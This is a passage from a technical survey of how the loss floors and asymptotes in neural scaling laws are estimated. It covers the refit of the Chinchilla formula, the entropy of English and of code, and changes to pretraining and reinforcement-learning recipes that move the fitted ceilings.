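| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The floor and the data exponent rose together, while the model-size term hardly changed. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, both versions predict a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla they predict 1.92 and 1.97, and at infinite scale their predictions differ by 0.12.

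Much of this disagreement came from a computing mistake rather than from ambiguous data. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the total error no longer falls noticeably. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, which made each improvement look so small that the program stopped too early. A lead author later confirmed this. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

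The early stop also explains the narrow confidence intervals. To estimate uncertainty, the DeepMind group drew many random resamples of their runs and refitted the formula to each. Every refit stopped close to where it had started, so the estimates barely varied. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. They estimated the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. For a model like Chinchilla, the original constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used.

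The small standard error on the refit's floor of 1.82 covers only chance variation among runs, given the formula and the choice of data. Restoring the five excluded runs, 2% of the total, moves the floor, E, to 1.89 and β to 0.452, and raises B to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained the same floor of 1.8172 from the 240 runs, but they also fitted a separate data curve for each model size. These curves had about a sixth of the single formula's squared error, and their exponents ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The extra constants explain some of that improvement, but if β does vary with model size, a formula with a single β is only an approximation, and so is its floor. Bryant and Liu fitted a different formula to the same experiments, and their interval of 0.42 to 1.88 is probably a better measure of the uncertainty.

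Advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data is less fragile, because adding the same constant to every model's loss doesn't change which model has the lowest loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis under several perturbations and confirmed its advice.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much predictions for larger runs can vary among curves that fit the same data. They took four published sets of training runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3, and fitted each by the usual method. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute. The most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss.

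Poor optimisation caused part of that spread, since the usual method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 74.6. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for very different models that fit the same data about equally well.

### With a floor or without one

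Leaving the floor out of the formula still assumes a value for it, which is zero. Barkeshli and colleagues compared fits with and without a floor on six models from Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Including a floor nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the squared error almost tenfold. This is good evidence that the curve bends on log-log axes, but much weaker evidence for any particular floor, because the fit estimates three constants from only six points. Any floor estimated this way would also apply only to models trained on that amount of data.

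They also warn that subtracting the floor to straighten the plot requires an extremely accurate estimate of it. If a model has a loss of 1.95, subtracting the original Chinchilla floor leaves 0.26, while subtracting the refitted one leaves 0.13. The choice of floor therefore changes the value plotted on the logarithmic axis by a factor of two.

Sometimes the data cannot show whether there is a floor. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes models that sort jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider, into 210 classes. The fitted floor fell to the lowest value the search allowed, practically zero, but values up to about 0.2 were also consistent with the data, depending on how the fit weighted the errors. The true floor is above zero because no classifier can be perfect at this task, but the paper reports only an upper limit. With the floor held near zero, the data exponent looked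 precise, at 0.057 to 0.063, but allowing a higher floor raised it to as much as 0.09.

The opposite error, finding a floor that does not exist, is also easy to make. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) collected 117 published curves relating models' error to a resource such as parameters, compute or response time. Half of them had 11 measurements or fewer. Ignatov then simulated curves of various shapes, all with a true floor of zero, measured them in a similar way, and fitted a power law with a floor. Depending on the shape, the fitted floor made up from 1% to 98% of the error. The median for the published curves was 96%, which a curve with no floor could also produce. The published floors may be real, but the fits alone are not enough to show that they are.

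Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they use clinical trials to estimate the cure fraction, the share of patients who will never relapse. If a trial ends after five years, they can't distinguish a cured patient from one who will relapse in the tenth year unless they assume a shape for the rest of the relapse curve.

### A floor below every observed loss

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) examines ensembles, groups of models whose predictions are pooled, and asks what share of the reducible loss pooling removes. Calculating that share requires a value for the floor, E, because the denominator is L − E.

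For a collection of educational web text, their working floor was 0.593 bits per byte (a bit is the unit for base-2 logarithms, and a byte is roughly one character of English). They obtained it by extrapolating the losses of publicly released models. It was 7% below the lowest loss any model had reached under the same conditions, which was 0.638, by Kimi-K2-Base.

When they repeated the calculations with 0.638 as the floor, the exponent for the reducible loss of their own small models changed only from 0.187 to 0.199. They also tested the fitted curves on model sizes left out of the fit. The typical error was 0.0290 bits with the lower floor, 0.0303 with the higher one, and 0.0304 when the floor was fitted too. Differences this small give little reason to prefer either floor.

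To estimate the uncertainty in E for web text collected in August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fixed E at a series of values, refitted the loss curves each time, and kept every value whose squared error was at most about 26% above the minimum. The best value was 0.317 nats per byte, and the acceptable values ranged from 0.260 to 0.352. They lowered the upper end to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss.

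No predictor's expected loss can be lower than the entropy of the text, so any loss a model achieves on a large enough sample puts an upper limit on that entropy. This is one of the few firm constraints available. A model's failure to achieve a lower loss does not establish a lower limit, because a better model might still succeed.

Their fits project that pooling would remove between 17% and 42% of the reducible loss for Qwen models with a trillion parameters, depending on the floor. They found that this share grows with model size for every floor in the accepted range, and that the trend reverses only for much lower floors, such as zero.

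### How far the remedies go

Better fitting methods can prevent the mistake in the original Chinchilla fit. Once α and β are fixed, Hoffmann's formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares can solve for those three directly, leaving only the two exponents to search over. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) recommends this after finding that the usual five-constant search is ill-conditioned even on data without noise. Mlodozeniec and Frei's program divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error possible in each box, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit. The remaining boxes give a guaranteed range of predictions for any larger scale, provided the formula is right. The method shows how much uncertainty the data leave but does not reduce it.

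Fitting over a wider range of scales reduces the uncertainty about the asymptote, but each further factor of ten in scale takes about ten times as much compute. Extending the range downwards takes little compute, though very small models are the most likely to depart from the formula. Saving compute elsewhere can free some for large runs. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, trained many models briefly, stopped the less promising ones and continued with the rest. This gave accurate curves with as little as 1.3% of the compute needed to train every model to the end. However, they fitted a power law without a floor, so their confidence bounds leave out the uncertainty about where the curve levels off.

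Caballero and colleagues held back the largest runs, which tests a fit only on the next stretch of the curve. In the example with floors of 1.00 and 1.25, the two predictions would differ by only 0.023 for a held-out run at ten times the previous maximum. A formula that extrapolates well over one distance may not do so over a greater one. *Skaling* (2026) introduces a formula that, on one collection of runs, had about half the error of Hoffmann's within the fitted range and less than half for larger models or more data. In far extrapolation, the two had nearly equal errors, and a variant of Hoffmann's formula had about a third of the error of either.

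An estimated floor is more trustworthy if several formulas give similar values, although the formulas may share a false assumption. Predictive accuracy often doesn't show which formula is better. Ignatov tested a power law with a floor and a different curve with the same number of constants on about 2,000 held-out measurements, and their median errors were 2.60% and 2.57%, respectively.

Bayesian methods replace the single best curve with a range. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible curve before any data arrive, and then raise or lower those probabilities according to how well each curve fits. The neural network that Lee and colleagues trained on artificial scaling curves does this in one step. On 72 image-classification curves, its typical error was about 3%, against 4% for the broken power law. In all four groups of curves tested, it also gave more probability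 on average to the results that followed than single formulas did when fitted with a standard Bayesian sampling method. An older formula predicted better on the simplest curves, which came from machine translation and language modelling. Lee and colleagues suspect that training on so many complicated shapes made the network's predictions worse there.

Their network predicts results at chosen larger scales but doesn't estimate a limit. A Bayesian estimate of the limit would depend heavily on the prior. If the true floor in the earlier ten-run example were 1.00, an analyst who began with even odds between 1.00 and 1.25 would typically end at about four to one in favour of 1.00. An analyst who began at ten to one in favour of 1.25 would typically still favour 1.25.

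## Is the floor of a loss curve the entropy of the data?

Hoffmann and colleagues meant the constant E in their formula to represent the entropy of text. Entropy is a property of the language, and a short proof shows that no model can achieve a lower expected loss. But a fitted E equals the entropy only under further conditions, and in some cases the two clearly differ.

### Why no predictor can beat the entropy

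For a given context, let P(x) be the true probability that the next token is x, and Q(x) the probability that a model gives it. If x comes next, the model's loss is −ln Q(x), which has two parts:

−ln Q(x) = −ln P(x) + ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Averaging over every possible x, with weights P(x), gives

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P), the average of −ln P(x), is the entropy and depends only on the text. KL(P‖Q), the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from the model's wrong probabilities. The divergence is never negative. Since ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) is at most the average of Q(x)/P(x) − 1. Weighted by P(x), that second average is the sum of Q(x) minus the sum of P(x), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

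Suppose three tokens can come next, with true probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The entropy is 1.04 nats. A model that gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 has an expected loss of 1.21 nats, so its divergence is 0.17. A better model could remove the 0.17 but not the 1.04.

The same identity holds for a whole text, averaged over its contexts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses it to equate the floor with the Bayes-optimal loss, the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that this loss is unavoidable and bound a real model's divergence by the sum of two errors, which correspond to the data and model-size terms in Hoffmann's formula.

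The identity implies that the loss of ever larger models approaches the entropy only if their divergence goes to zero. Some divergence remains at any size if no model of a given design can represent the true probabilities. Some also remains if the training text differs from the test text, because the model then learns the wrong probabilities even from unlimited data. In both cases the true asymptote is above the entropy. The fitted E is an estimate of that asymptote, and statistical error can make it too high or too low.

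### Reading the constant as entropy

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI make the fullest case for the entropy reading in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They trained Transformers on images, videos, captioned images and mathematics problems, and fitted a power law with a floor to the loss in each domain. They interpreted the floor as the entropy of the data and the rest as the model's divergence from the data distribution. They state that this interpretation assumes an infinitely large Transformer with infinite data could model the data exactly.

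The evidence is strongest for the smallest images. A colour image of 8×8 pixels has 192 tokens, three per pixel, and the fitted floor was 602 nats per image. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of that floor, so estimating it required little extrapolation. A separate fit of loss against the amount of data gave a floor of 599 nats. For 16×16 images, the two estimates were 2,023 and 2,013 nats. This close agreement suggests that these Transformers were converging on a real limit, although a different kind of model might have reached a lower loss.

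The floors of the larger images depend much more on extrapolation. On the fitted curves, coming within one nat of the floor takes 1,900 petaflop-days of compute for an 8×8 image and about 2.7 × 10^26 for a 32×32 image. (A petaflop-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second.)

| Images | Tokens per image | Floor per token (nats) | Floor per image (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 pixels | 192 | 3.13 | 602 |
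| 16×16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 2,026 |
| 32×32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.21 | 6,806 |
| 64×64 pixels, as 256 codes | 256 | 4.09 | 1,047 |
| 64×64 pixels, as 1,024 codes | 1,024 | 3.17 | 3,246 |

At higher resolution, the floor per image rises because there is more to predict, but the floor per token falls because neighbouring pixels resemble each other more. The last two rows describe the same photographs at the same resolution, but their floors per image differ by a factor of three. Before training, another network compressed each photograph into a short list of codes, losing some detail, so the floor is the entropy of those codes and not of the photographs.

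Text tokenisers usually lose nothing, so changing the tokeniser changes the entropy per token but not the entropy of a whole passage.

The mathematics problems test whether the floor is the entropy of the data, because each question determines its answer. Henighan and colleagues note that the entropy of the answers should therefore be zero. Yet on problems harder than those used in training, the fitted floor was 0.28 nats per token in the curve over model size and 0.14 in the curve over compute, so neither floor can be entropy. The mismatch between training and test problems probably explains part of these floors, since the researchers expected some loss to remain on the harder problems even if the training loss went to zero. They also suspected that weight decay, a training setting that discourages large parameters, had affected the compute curve.

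For language they used a pure power law. They wrote that even the largest GPT-3 models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language.

### Seventy years of measuring English

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published estimates of that entropy in 1951, long before language models. According to *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014), he used frequency tables to calculate 4.03 bits for a letter on its own, 3.32 for a letter given the one before it, and 3.1 given the two before it. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) Longer sequences are too numerous to tabulate, so he used a guessing game.

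*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) describes Shannon's guessing experiment. One person, reportedly Shannon's wife, saw the beginning of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guessed each following character until she got it right. Someone with identical guessing habits could reconstruct the passage from the number of guesses each character took, so the passage can't contain more information than those numbers. The entropy of those numbers is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text.

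*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports that Shannon's bounds for sequences of 100 letters were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The lower bound holds only for that length because more context could reduce the entropy further, so it is not a lower bound on the entropy rate, the entropy per letter with unlimited context.

In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next character, which reveals a probability for every character instead of just a ranking. Two people who bet on passages from a psychology book scored 1.26 and 1.30 bits per character. Ren and colleagues later repeated Shannon's game online with 683 people and 172,954 predictions. Extrapolating the 1,000 best sessions to unlimited context gave 1.22 bits. When they used only 100 sessions at a time, about as many observations as Shannon had at each context length, the estimates varied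 widely and were too low on average. The estimated floor also depended on the formula they fitted. With all the data, two formulas gave 1.35 and 1.39 bits, and another gave 1.57, which was higher than a value they had already measured. They could not rule out an entropy rate of zero.

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, used programs instead of people. They compared a recurrent neural network with two older methods on the One Billion Word corpus, a large collection of English news. The older methods were an n-gram model, which counts short sequences of characters, and the compression program PPM-d. For each method, they fitted a power law with a floor to the loss as training data increased.

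| Method | Lowest measured loss (bits per character) | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.210 | 1.144 |
| n-gram model | 1.451 | 1.210 |
| PPM-d | 1.442 | 1.302 |

All three floors are for the same text, so at most one can be its entropy. The network's measured loss was already well below the PPM-d floor and level with the n-gram floor, so those two floors were limits of the methods.

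Extrapolating the neural network to unlimited context and data lowered its floor to 1.12 bits per character, but this was probably too high as well. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018), published some months earlier, cites a word-level model with a loss of 4.55 bits per word on the same corpus. At about 5.3 characters per word, that is roughly 0.86 bits per character. The conversion is approximate because word-level models simplify rare words, but the gap is large.

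*LLMZip* (2023) converts bits per token to bits per character by dividing by the average number of characters per token. Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 nats is 2.44 bits per token, or about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character at four to five characters per token. This is only loosely comparable with 1.12 because the text is different. Still, estimates of the entropy of English have tended to fall as predictors have improved, as expected of upper bounds.

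### The limit depends on the context

In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's results and argued that the entropy per character keeps falling as the context grows, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the context's length. If he was right, the entropy rate is zero, and text would become almost perfectly predictable given enough context.

Researchers can test this over much longer contexts with language models than with people. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the code length, which is the loss in bits per character. On web text, it was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau, though much more slowly than the trend at shorter lengths would suggest. On poetry, it did seem to level off. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy,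 2026) extended the measurements to books and scientific documents of about 131,000 tokens. For all four models tested, the code length fell with each of about twelve doublings of the context.

A curve that falls at every doubling can still have a positive limit. Lufkin and colleagues found that the gain from doubling a context of length C shrinks as C^(−η), with η between 0.27 and 0.38. If η is 0.3, each doubling gains 81% as much as the one before, and all further doublings together would gain only about 4.3 times as much as the latest one. If the remaining code length is larger than that, it would never reach zero. The researchers treat the limit as unknown and base their main measures on differences between code lengths, where it cancels out.

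The same power law did not appear in other kinds of text. For computer code, the gain per doubling of context length stayed flat up to about a kilobyte. For proofs in the formal language Lean, it peaked at a few hundred bytes and then declined.

Context length therefore belongs in any statement about a floor. During training, a model predicts some tokens from a short context and others from a long one, and the loss averages over them all. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write H_n for the entropy of a token given the n tokens before it. With a context window of T tokens, the expected loss cannot fall below

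(H_1 + H_2 + … + H_T)/T

H_n falls as n grows, so this average is higher than the entropy rate, and a longer window lowers the average even when the text is the same.

In a theory by Cagnetta and colleagues, more data lower the loss mainly by letting the model use more distant tokens. A model can learn that two distant tokens are related only if the relationship can be told apart from chance, and weaker relationships need more examples. The theory closely predicted the slopes of the data curves for small Transformers trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

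### Two floors for computer code

In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), Luo, Zheng and colleagues trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public code. They fitted the losses with Hoffmann's formula (the Chinchilla law) and with the more flexible Farseer law, in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. The Chinchilla law gave a floor of 0.2193, while the Farseer law gave 0.0000008, practically zero.

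The Farseer law fit somewhat better than the Chinchilla law, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. It also did better on three larger training runs outside the fitted data, with errors of 0.1% to 1.0% against 1.7% to 3.5%. But the lowest loss in those runs was 0.254, above both floors, so they could not rule out either one.

The Farseer law does not have to give a floor near zero. With unlimited data, the fitted version leaves a loss of

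e^(−0.0047·N^0.239 − 0.8188)

Because the exponent of N is positive and its coefficient is negative, this expression falls towards zero as N grows. If the exponent were negative, the expression would level off at a positive value. The near-zero floor is therefore an extrapolation from how the curve bends between 0.2 and 3.8 billion parameters. At 3.8 billion parameters the expression is already about 0.18, less than the Chinchilla floor. At 1.4 trillion it is 0.01, or 4% of the lowest loss in the larger runs. It would be surprising if unseen code, with its names and design choices, were that predictable.

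Luo and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for a floor near zero. A model with a context of 4,096 tokens predicts the last token from the 4,095 before it. There are vastly more possible sequences of that length than any corpus contains, so almost every sequence that occurs does so only once. Exactly one token follows it in the corpus, so that token has an empirical probability of 1 and the next-token entropy is zero. They conclude that the entropy of any finite corpus falls towards zero as the context grows.

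The entropy of a fixed corpus, given enough context, can be close to zero even when the entropy of new text from the same source is not. Consider a record of a million fair coin flips. There are about a trillion possible sequences of 40 flips, so nearly every sequence of 40 in the record occurs only once and determines the flip that follows it there. Within the record, the entropy of the next flip given the previous 40 is therefore close to zero. A new flip of the coin still has an entropy of one bit, however long the record is. A lookup table of the million flips would have zero loss on the record but wouldn't help predict new flips.

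The researchers in the code study measured loss on 6.3 million tokens of a company's private code, after checking that none of it overlapped with the training data. This loss is limited by the entropy of the process by which programmers write such code. The floor is also supposed to be the loss at infinite data, whereas the argument holds the corpus fixed while the context grows. If the context stays fixed and the corpus grows, sequences start to recur, and their frequencies approach the true probabilities.

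A similar effect distorts entropy estimates based on word counts. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* estimates 3.46 bits per word for the One Billion Word corpus but only 1.50 for the Penn Treebank, a much smaller collection. The true entropy of English is unlikely to differ by more than a factor of two between them. The Penn Treebank probably has too few repeated sequences to show how much the next word can vary.

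None of this proves that the entropy of code is far above zero. Programs are repetitive, and long contexts may make them very predictable. The floor for this test could also exceed the entropy, because the models were trained on public code and tested on private code.

### A floor without any entropy

A loss curve can also need a floor to be fitted well when the loss has nothing to do with entropy. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of GPT-4. At each token, a language model's state at a given layer is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to reconstruct this list by combining only a few patterns, called latents, from a large dictionary. Its loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, so the entropy identity does not apply.

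Adding a constant, which acts as a floor, substantially improved the fits to this loss, though Gao and colleagues wrote that they had not initially seen why there should be one. They noted that an infinitely large dictionary could contain a pattern for every possible state and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent. In the fitted formula, the floor is about 0.20 for an autoencoder that uses 32 latents at a time and about 0.18 for one that uses 128, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average state.

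One suggested explanation is that the states contain some unstructured noise. A dictionary can capture regular patterns efficiently, but it can reduce the error from noise only by covering the space of possible states more densely. With one latent at a time and noise in d dimensions, halving the error takes roughly 2^(d/2) times as many latents. For d = 1,000, that is 2^500. This part of the error does approach zero as the dictionary grows, but with an exponent of about 0.002. A dictionary a thousand times larger would reduce it by little more than 1%, so it looks constant over any range that researchers can measure.

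The floor of a language model's loss could also contain slow terms of this kind. If some regularities in text are so rare or complicated that models learn them extremely slowly, the fitted E would include the loss from not having learned them as well as the true entropy, and the fit alone could not separate the two.

### What entropy limits

Entropy sets the lowest achievable loss for predicting a particular kind of text from a particular context, and adding information to the context can lower that minimum. When Henighan and colleagues gave their models captions for 32×32 images, an average caption gave billion-parameter models about 8 nats of information about its image.

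The entropy of text includes every choice that its writers could have made differently. Where two words would serve equally well, a predictor must divide its probability between them and incurs a loss whichever comes next. A system that writes text for someone can use either word. This entropy limits performance on a task only if success means matching what a particular person would have produced. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* considers business tasks with such a subjective component. If a task of this kind requires a loss below the entropy that no added context can remove, the paper recommends redefining the task so that people handle the subjective part.

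Entropy does not measure difficulty. A fair coin toss has the highest entropy possible for two outcomes, although there is nothing to learn about it. The answer to a well-posed mathematics question has zero entropy given the question, whether the question is a simple sum or a famous open problem.

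## Can a better training method move the asymptote?

Entropy limits every predictor, but a fitted asymptote may describe only one training recipe. Researchers can test this by changing the recipe, keeping the problem the same and fitting the curve again. In 2025, they did this in two large sets of experiments, one for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, and the asymptote moved in both.

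### Fixed data and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by about 3%. They therefore asked how low the loss can go with fixed data and unlimited compute. With no compute budget at which to compare training methods, they ranked them by the asymptotes of their scaling curves.

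The main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model of 10 million parameters, so the largest model was 140 times that size.

The standard recipe in this situation is to repeat the text several times (each pass is called an epoch) and make the model larger. Both helped up to a point, after which the models overfitted and their loss on new text rose. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, and the best loss was 3.75 nats per token.

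Kim and colleagues then changed the regularisation, the part of a recipe that discourages memorising. They used weight decay, which keeps parameters small and which developers often leave at 0.1. The researchers tuned it separately for each model size, together with the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, which followed

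L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the model roughly halves its distance from the asymptote, and the largest model was already within about 0.04 nats of it. The extrapolation to infinite size is therefore much shorter than in the Chinchilla fits, although a curve with three constants and four data points leaves little to check it against.

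Incomplete tuning can produce a false plateau. When Kim and colleagues tuned the number of epochs on the smallest model and reused it for the larger ones, the loss levelled off much sooner. When they did the same with weight decay, larger models were not consistently better. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that larger models could learn little more from 200 million tokens.

### Many small models instead of one large one

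Kim and colleagues next trained an ensemble of K models of the same size on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different data order. They averaged the models' logits, the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each token and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

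This helps because the ensemble's loss on any token equals the average loss of its members plus ln Z, where Z is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling. Z is never more than 1, so ln Z is never positive and the ensemble's loss is never higher than that average. The ensemble gains nothing if its members all give the same probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Then Z is 0.91, and the ensemble's loss is 0.09 nats below the members' average whichever token comes next.

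That doesn't explain why several small models should beat one large one, and some theoretical models of scaling predict that they won't. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that when data contain several clues to the same answer, a single model tends to learn one of them, while models trained independently happen to learn different ones. In line with this theory, ten models trained jointly as a single system were only 0.02 nats better than one model.

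With 300-million-parameter members, the ensemble's fitted limit was 3.34, and three members were enough to beat 3.43, the limit for a single model of infinite size. The researchers then retuned the members for the ensemble, doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay. Each member's own loss rose from 3.57 to 3.71, but the ensemble's limit fell to 3.27, apparently because members that overfit in different ways complement one another.

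Finally, they let both the number of members and the size of each grow. They estimated the limit for an infinite ensemble at each of four model sizes, then fitted a second curve, with an asymptote of 3.17, to those four limits.

| Recipe | What grows without limit | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing; best measured result | 3.75 |
| Regularised | model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | number of models | 3.34 |
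| The same, retuned for the ensemble | number of models | 3.27 |
| Joint | number and size of models | 3.17 |

The text and the architecture were the same throughout. Perplexity falls from about 43 at the top of the table to about 24 at the bottom.

### What the 5.17-fold saving means

Kim and colleagues also expressed these gains as savings in data. They found the standard recipe's best loss for 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the four results. That curve reaches 3.17 at about 1.03 billion tokens. With unlimited compute for both, the joint recipe should therefore reach the same loss with 200 million tokens as the standard recipe does with 5.17 times as many.

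The billion tokens lie within the range of the measurements, but the 3.17 is an extrapolation. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a 3.75-fold saving. For the regularised recipe, the saving is 2.29-fold at the asymptote and 2.09-fold for the best model they trained. These multiples are large partly because loss falls slowly with data. The fitted exponent is about 0.235, so using five times as much data removes only about a third of the loss above the floor.

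In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted no curve but continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because smaller batches and repeated epochs had already raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

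Even a small model can reach a loss below the asymptote of 3.43. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original, which gave a loss of 3.36. A single teacher with a loss of 3.71 could also produce a student of its own size with a loss of about 3.43 when the student trained on both real and generated text. With generated text alone, the student's loss was 4.07.

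When they repeated the regularised fit with three sets of random seeds, the asymptote varied by at most 0.02, much less than the differences between recipes. They did not run this test on the two-stage fit that produced the 3.17, and they describe all their asymptotes as rough estimates.

Other researchers have since adopted the approach. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also targets the best loss attainable from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) applies the same measure of data savings to training on machine-written text. On long passages of Python code and Wikipedia articles, simple rephrasings of the training documents showed more signs of a plateau than megadocs, a different synthetic format.

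### A recipe that gets worse with more compute

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (October 2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues report a stranger result of poor tuning. They reproduced a recipe that Lovelace and colleagues had published earlier that year, which keeps weight decay fixed and includes a penalty for overfitting in its scaling formula. With 100 million tokens, the lowest loss was 3.35 nats, at about 10^19 operations. The formula predicted that the best achievable loss would rise with more compute, because extra compute has to go into a larger model or more epochs, and both increase the penalty when the text is repeated.

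Baron and colleagues made weight decay depend on scale. Their rule sets it in proportion to

U^(−0.870) · N^0.398 · R^0.660

for U unique tokens, N parameters and R epochs, so doubling the number of epochs calls for 58% more weight decay. They also allowed ensembles. The loss was then 3.27 at 10^19 operations and below 3.20 at 10^20, where it was still falling. (These losses are not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, who used different text.)

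A lower fitted asymptote is only a forecast until someone trains the larger models, as one of the researchers' comparisons shows. The fitted curve for the new weight-decay rule without ensembles also had a lower asymptote than the earlier recipe's. But as the researchers used more compute, the measured loss drifted above the prediction and eventually rose. They suspect that the formula was extrapolating to models or numbers of epochs too far beyond those in the fit.

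These methods matter most when compute is plentiful relative to data. By the researchers' rule of thumb, training a second ensemble member on a dataset of U tokens becomes worthwhile above about 14,000 · U^1.9 operations. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that threshold is 1.7 × 10^27 operations, nearly 3,000 times what Chinchilla used, though the rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens.

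### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used the asymptote A of their sigmoid in the same way, to compare methods of reinforcement learning. Their study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI processor running for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers measured progress by having the model attempt each of 1,000 held-back problems from the set 16 times. They varied one part of the method at a time and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

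For their longest run, they fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, and extrapolated it to 100,000. The measured scores followed the prediction closely. They also fitted a curve to a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, using data up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and its scores stayed close to that curve up to 45,000.

The test was less demanding than the doubling of compute suggests. The fitted constants for the long run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 hours) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise over the second half of the run was therefore at most 0.03. The result rules out a late surge and also a collapse, which is common in reinforcement learning, but most of the levelling off had already happened within the fitted data.

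### A ceiling made of rounding differences

The most striking change to a ceiling came from changing the number format. In this kind of training, some processors run the model to generate answers, and others use the graded answers to adjust its parameters. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training method weights each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, which makes it sensitive to small discrepancies. Khatri and colleagues had both groups calculate the model's final layer in 32-bit floating point, a more precise format, as MiniMax-M1's developers had done. This raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

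Both figures come from runs of only a few thousand GPU-hours, because the original method became unstable after about 3,500. The size of the effect also depended on the rest of the recipe. In later experiments, the researchers started from the full ScaleRL recipe, undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings for all the versions, including the one without the precision fix, were within 0.02 of one another. The fix helped again on the larger Scout model.

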